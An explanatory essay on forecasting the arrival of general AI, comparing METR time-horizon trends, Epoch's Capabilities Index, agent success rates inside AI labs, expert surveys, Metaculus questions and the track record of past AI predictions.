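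The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks. With the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the older set and 214 minutes on the new one.

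For a simple projection, take 16 hours, METR's minimum estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, and

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

so the horizon has to double 3.4 times. That takes about 14 months at four months per doubling, which gives May 2027, or 24 months at seven, which gives March 2028. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* did the same sum from earlier models and got the end of 2027 at the faster rate.

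The 16-hour figure is only a rough lower bound. METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable, because the strongest models fail at too few of its tasks to show the task length at which their success rate drops to half. Only 31 of the January tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and used estimates for the other 26. An error in the starting figure has a limited effect on the projected date. If the true horizon was 32 hours, the date comes one doubling sooner, or four months at the faster rate. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect, because it applies to every doubling.

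In November 2026, METR published a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. That length was 16 hours in March, and OpenAI released Astra in September. By then, it would have reached 45 hours if it doubled every four months, or 29 hours if it doubled every seven. The new result fits the faster rate better, although METR changed the tasks between the two measurements.

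Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so part of the growth between them required relatively little improvement. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the objection is weaker for the trend of 2025 and 2026.

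### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a year or two, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses them so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

comes close to the scores that models actually got. The constant α differs between benchmarks. This is like an Elo rating with benchmarks as the opponents, and two models that never took the same test are still comparable if other models connect them.

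Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is one doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year is one every 3.7 months.

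The index and the horizons agree well, but they are not independent evidence. Both come mostly from tasks with a clear right answer, so both would be wrong in the same direction if AI systems improved faster at such tasks than at other work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

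### The same models at ordinary work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often coding agents (models that use tools to work through a task) completed its researchers' tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's tasks suggest a time horizon of about 40 hours, but agents at OpenAI failed more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. Their success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

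These four percentages allow a rough fit of METR's curve, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range. The estimated 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, because β fell from 1 to about 0.66. The agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable at short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they are far below two hours, the shortest task length used in the fit.

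Naam, who uses OpenAI's fuller data and allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also gets a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. He gets 9 minutes from similar figures published by Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. He argues that the gap is growing, which is a fair reading at 80% success. At 50%, the horizon for the same work grows not much more slowly than METR's, but from a far lower starting point. If that growth continued, the horizon in OpenAI's own work would reach a working month in 2029 instead of 2027.

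METR expects a gap of this kind. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people it times start without background knowledge, as a new employee would. A researcher who knows the project is much faster, so work that takes that researcher two hours might take a METR contractor a day. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

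Models are also weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests in METR's November update. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This may be because these tasks have no answer that a program can check, which also held back progress in conversation.

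### When AI speeds up AI research

A constant doubling time assumes that research continues at its present speed. If AI systems take over more of that research, the doublings could get shorter. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40.

METR studied whether the use of AI was speeding up AI progress inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

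Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The comparison may also exaggerate the recent acceleration, because progress from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

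The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, builds this feedback into a forecasting model. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

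Part of that 18-month shift came from data, as METR's revised figures and three newer models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also made a judgement that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so his impression of that model could account for about a third of the shift.

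The forecast also assumes that the doublings will get faster. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours in early 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is nine doublings away, so a steady doubling time of four months would reach it in early 2029. Reaching it by mid-2028 requires shorter doubling times. The forecast isn't unreasonable, but it combines a trend with two debatable assumptions about how long a horizon is enough and how much AI speeds up research.

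### Surveys and forecasting platforms

AI Impacts, a research project, asks researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast for a 50% chance of this was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, and 2042 in the latest. The median moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that recent news strongly influences the answers.

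The wording of the question changes the forecasts even more. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. The two dates should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks, so the published AI researchers who responded evidently do not forecast AI consistently.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel combines experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050 in a survey in April and May 2026. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median expert considers 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

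Many researchers in newer surveys doubt that current methods are enough to produce AGI. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers, in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews put a similar question to 103 researchers in October 2026, and about 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must hold both views, perhaps because they expect the breakthrough soon. The sample is small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

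Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, avoids vague wording by listing criteria. For its "weakly general AI" question, one system has to do all of the following:

- pass a text-based Turing test strict enough for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a hard set of the pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, after training on fewer than ten of its papers
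- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to discuss what it is doing, so four separate programs packaged together would not qualify. The list is relevant to the gap between narrow and general ability because the same system must hold a conversation and play a video game. But the exact criteria can make the question hard to resolve. Taken literally, the limit on SAT papers excludes any model trained on a large part of the internet, however good it is at mathematics. The Loebner Prize has ended, so someone must decide what would have satisfied its judges. A late forecast date may therefore reflect doubts about how the criteria will be applied as much as doubts about AI.

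Metaculus also has a harder question that adds a two-hour Turing test with images and sound and requires the system to assemble a model car. The median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by the end of 2024. Much of the difficulty is robotics, which the ECI and METR's time horizons do not measure.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
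|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report 2026* | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | an AI company would give up its human engineers before its AI | mid-2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| AI Impacts, latest survey | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | better than top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
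| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

Some of these gaps come from different definitions. Kokotajlo's milestone concerns software engineering alone, where models are strongest and programs can check much of the work, so it should come before the others. Lee points out that nobody can fairly judge the *State of AI Report*'s prediction, since it does not define what has to happen in 2027.

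Hassabis and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree about how fast AI will improve. His date is more than 20 years earlier than the panel's, even though his definition of AGI is at least as demanding. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he would test a system by training it only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Most people in the top tenth of their profession would fail this test.

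### The record of past forecasts

Forecasts about games have been wrong in both directions. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, an astrophysicist told the New York Times that Go might take another hundred years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed ten years. AlphaGo won less than two years later, which Hassabis writes was a decade before many experts thought possible.

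Extending the trend in Go programs' strength would not have predicted when one would beat the champion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that the programs were gaining about one dan, or amateur rank, a year and might beat the champion in about a decade if that continued. The estimate was sensible for programs that relied on Monte Carlo tree search, but DeepMind changed the method. A trend in test results depends on the methods in use, so it can break when a new method arrives or an old one stops producing gains. The second is the corresponding risk for today's horizons.

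Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016, shortly after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Some of the dates in the researchers' median forecasts have now passed, and AI systems reached other milestones earlier than forecast.

| Task | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | about 2022 | not met by then |
| Write a good high-school essay | about 2026 | met by language models by 2023 |
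| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they had | about 2034 | open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | about 2050 | DeepSeek reported a score above the top human's in 2025, on the 2024 problems |

The Go question was about learning from as few games as a person does. AlphaGo Zero, which trained on 4.9 million games, did not attempt this, so the experts' answer does not prove that they missed a result that had already happened, though people sometimes quote it as proof. The mathematics forecast was wrong by about 25 years, and the laundry forecast was too optimistic. Researchers judged poorly the order in which machines would master tasks, and an overall date for AGI depends on a judgement about the last tasks in that order.

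Forecasters who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen. His own forecasts were also too slow. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee reports that predictions they made in January 2026 for the whole year already looked too cautious a month later.

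AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September 2026, four had failed, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fifth, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The two records can be reconciled because the ledger covers the most prominent predictions and marks them right or wrong at the deadline, while Todd measures how far off people were. In the ledger, a forecast that comes true four months late fails just like one that is wrong by 40 years. The size of the error matters more to anyone planning around these forecasts, but Todd's 18 months were a period of rapid progress, which would make almost any cautious forecaster look bad.

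### The slower view and the faster one

Sceptics make two arguments, one about the design of language models and one about cost. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that a system trained mainly on text never acquires a proper model of the physical world and so cannot plan in it. Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to work with explicit rules and stored facts to reason reliably. Both have a stake in the outcome, since LeCun left Meta to found a company that develops an alternative and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on this criticism. The results on unfamiliar chess positions fit their argument, but Astra's success at games it had never seen counts against the stronger versions of it.

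The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning needs a great deal of computing power for each further gain, and that companies have been able to increase that power quickly because they began with so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, a company can multiply that share by 50 and still have half the budget left. Once the share reaches half, it can only double before the whole budget has to grow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives the same reason for expecting growth in horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, from about tenfold a year towards the earlier threefold. METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. This argument deserves more weight than LeCun's in forecasting the next few years, because it predicts a change that METR's next measurements could show.

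Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic's head, Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, or by January 2028. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Hassabis has shortened his estimate, from five to ten years in December 2025, to around 2030 in May 2026, to 2028 or 2029 in October. He cites the progress of agents, but says AI still lacks abilities including continuous learning from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. OpenAI is more guarded about its own laboratory, where it says people are still central to research.

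These people see unreleased models and internal results, and Todd's comparison suggests that their optimism has made their forecasts only slightly less accurate. They also raise money on the promise of future systems, and Anthropic has recently sold shares to the public. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. These motives are a reason to give more weight to measurements that outsiders can repeat, though they do not make the forecast dates wrong. Outsiders cannot yet repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic.

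### Did progress in one game ever predict general progress?

In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. But Deep Blue's search and hand-written formula contributed almost nothing to work on language or vision in the following decade, and its victory was no basis for predicting when machines would handle either.

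Go provides better evidence that more general systems were coming. In his retrospective, Hassabis quotes Lee Sedol calling AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future", and anyone who concluded in 2016 that neural networks would soon do much more would have been right. But the basis for that conclusion was the method rather than the win, and the same kind of network had already transformed image recognition in 2012. AlphaGo's win gave no indication that predicting the next word would lead to systems that could converse, or when it would do so.

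In 2019 OpenAI had both a narrow system and a more general one. In February it announced GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs but often drifted off topic and was no use at any game. In April its Dota 2 program beat the world champions. ChatGPT descends from GPT-2, although the Dota program looked more advanced at the time, judging by competitive results. OpenAI later taught GPT-3 to follow instructions using proximal policy optimisation, the same reinforcement learning algorithm it had used to train the Dota program.
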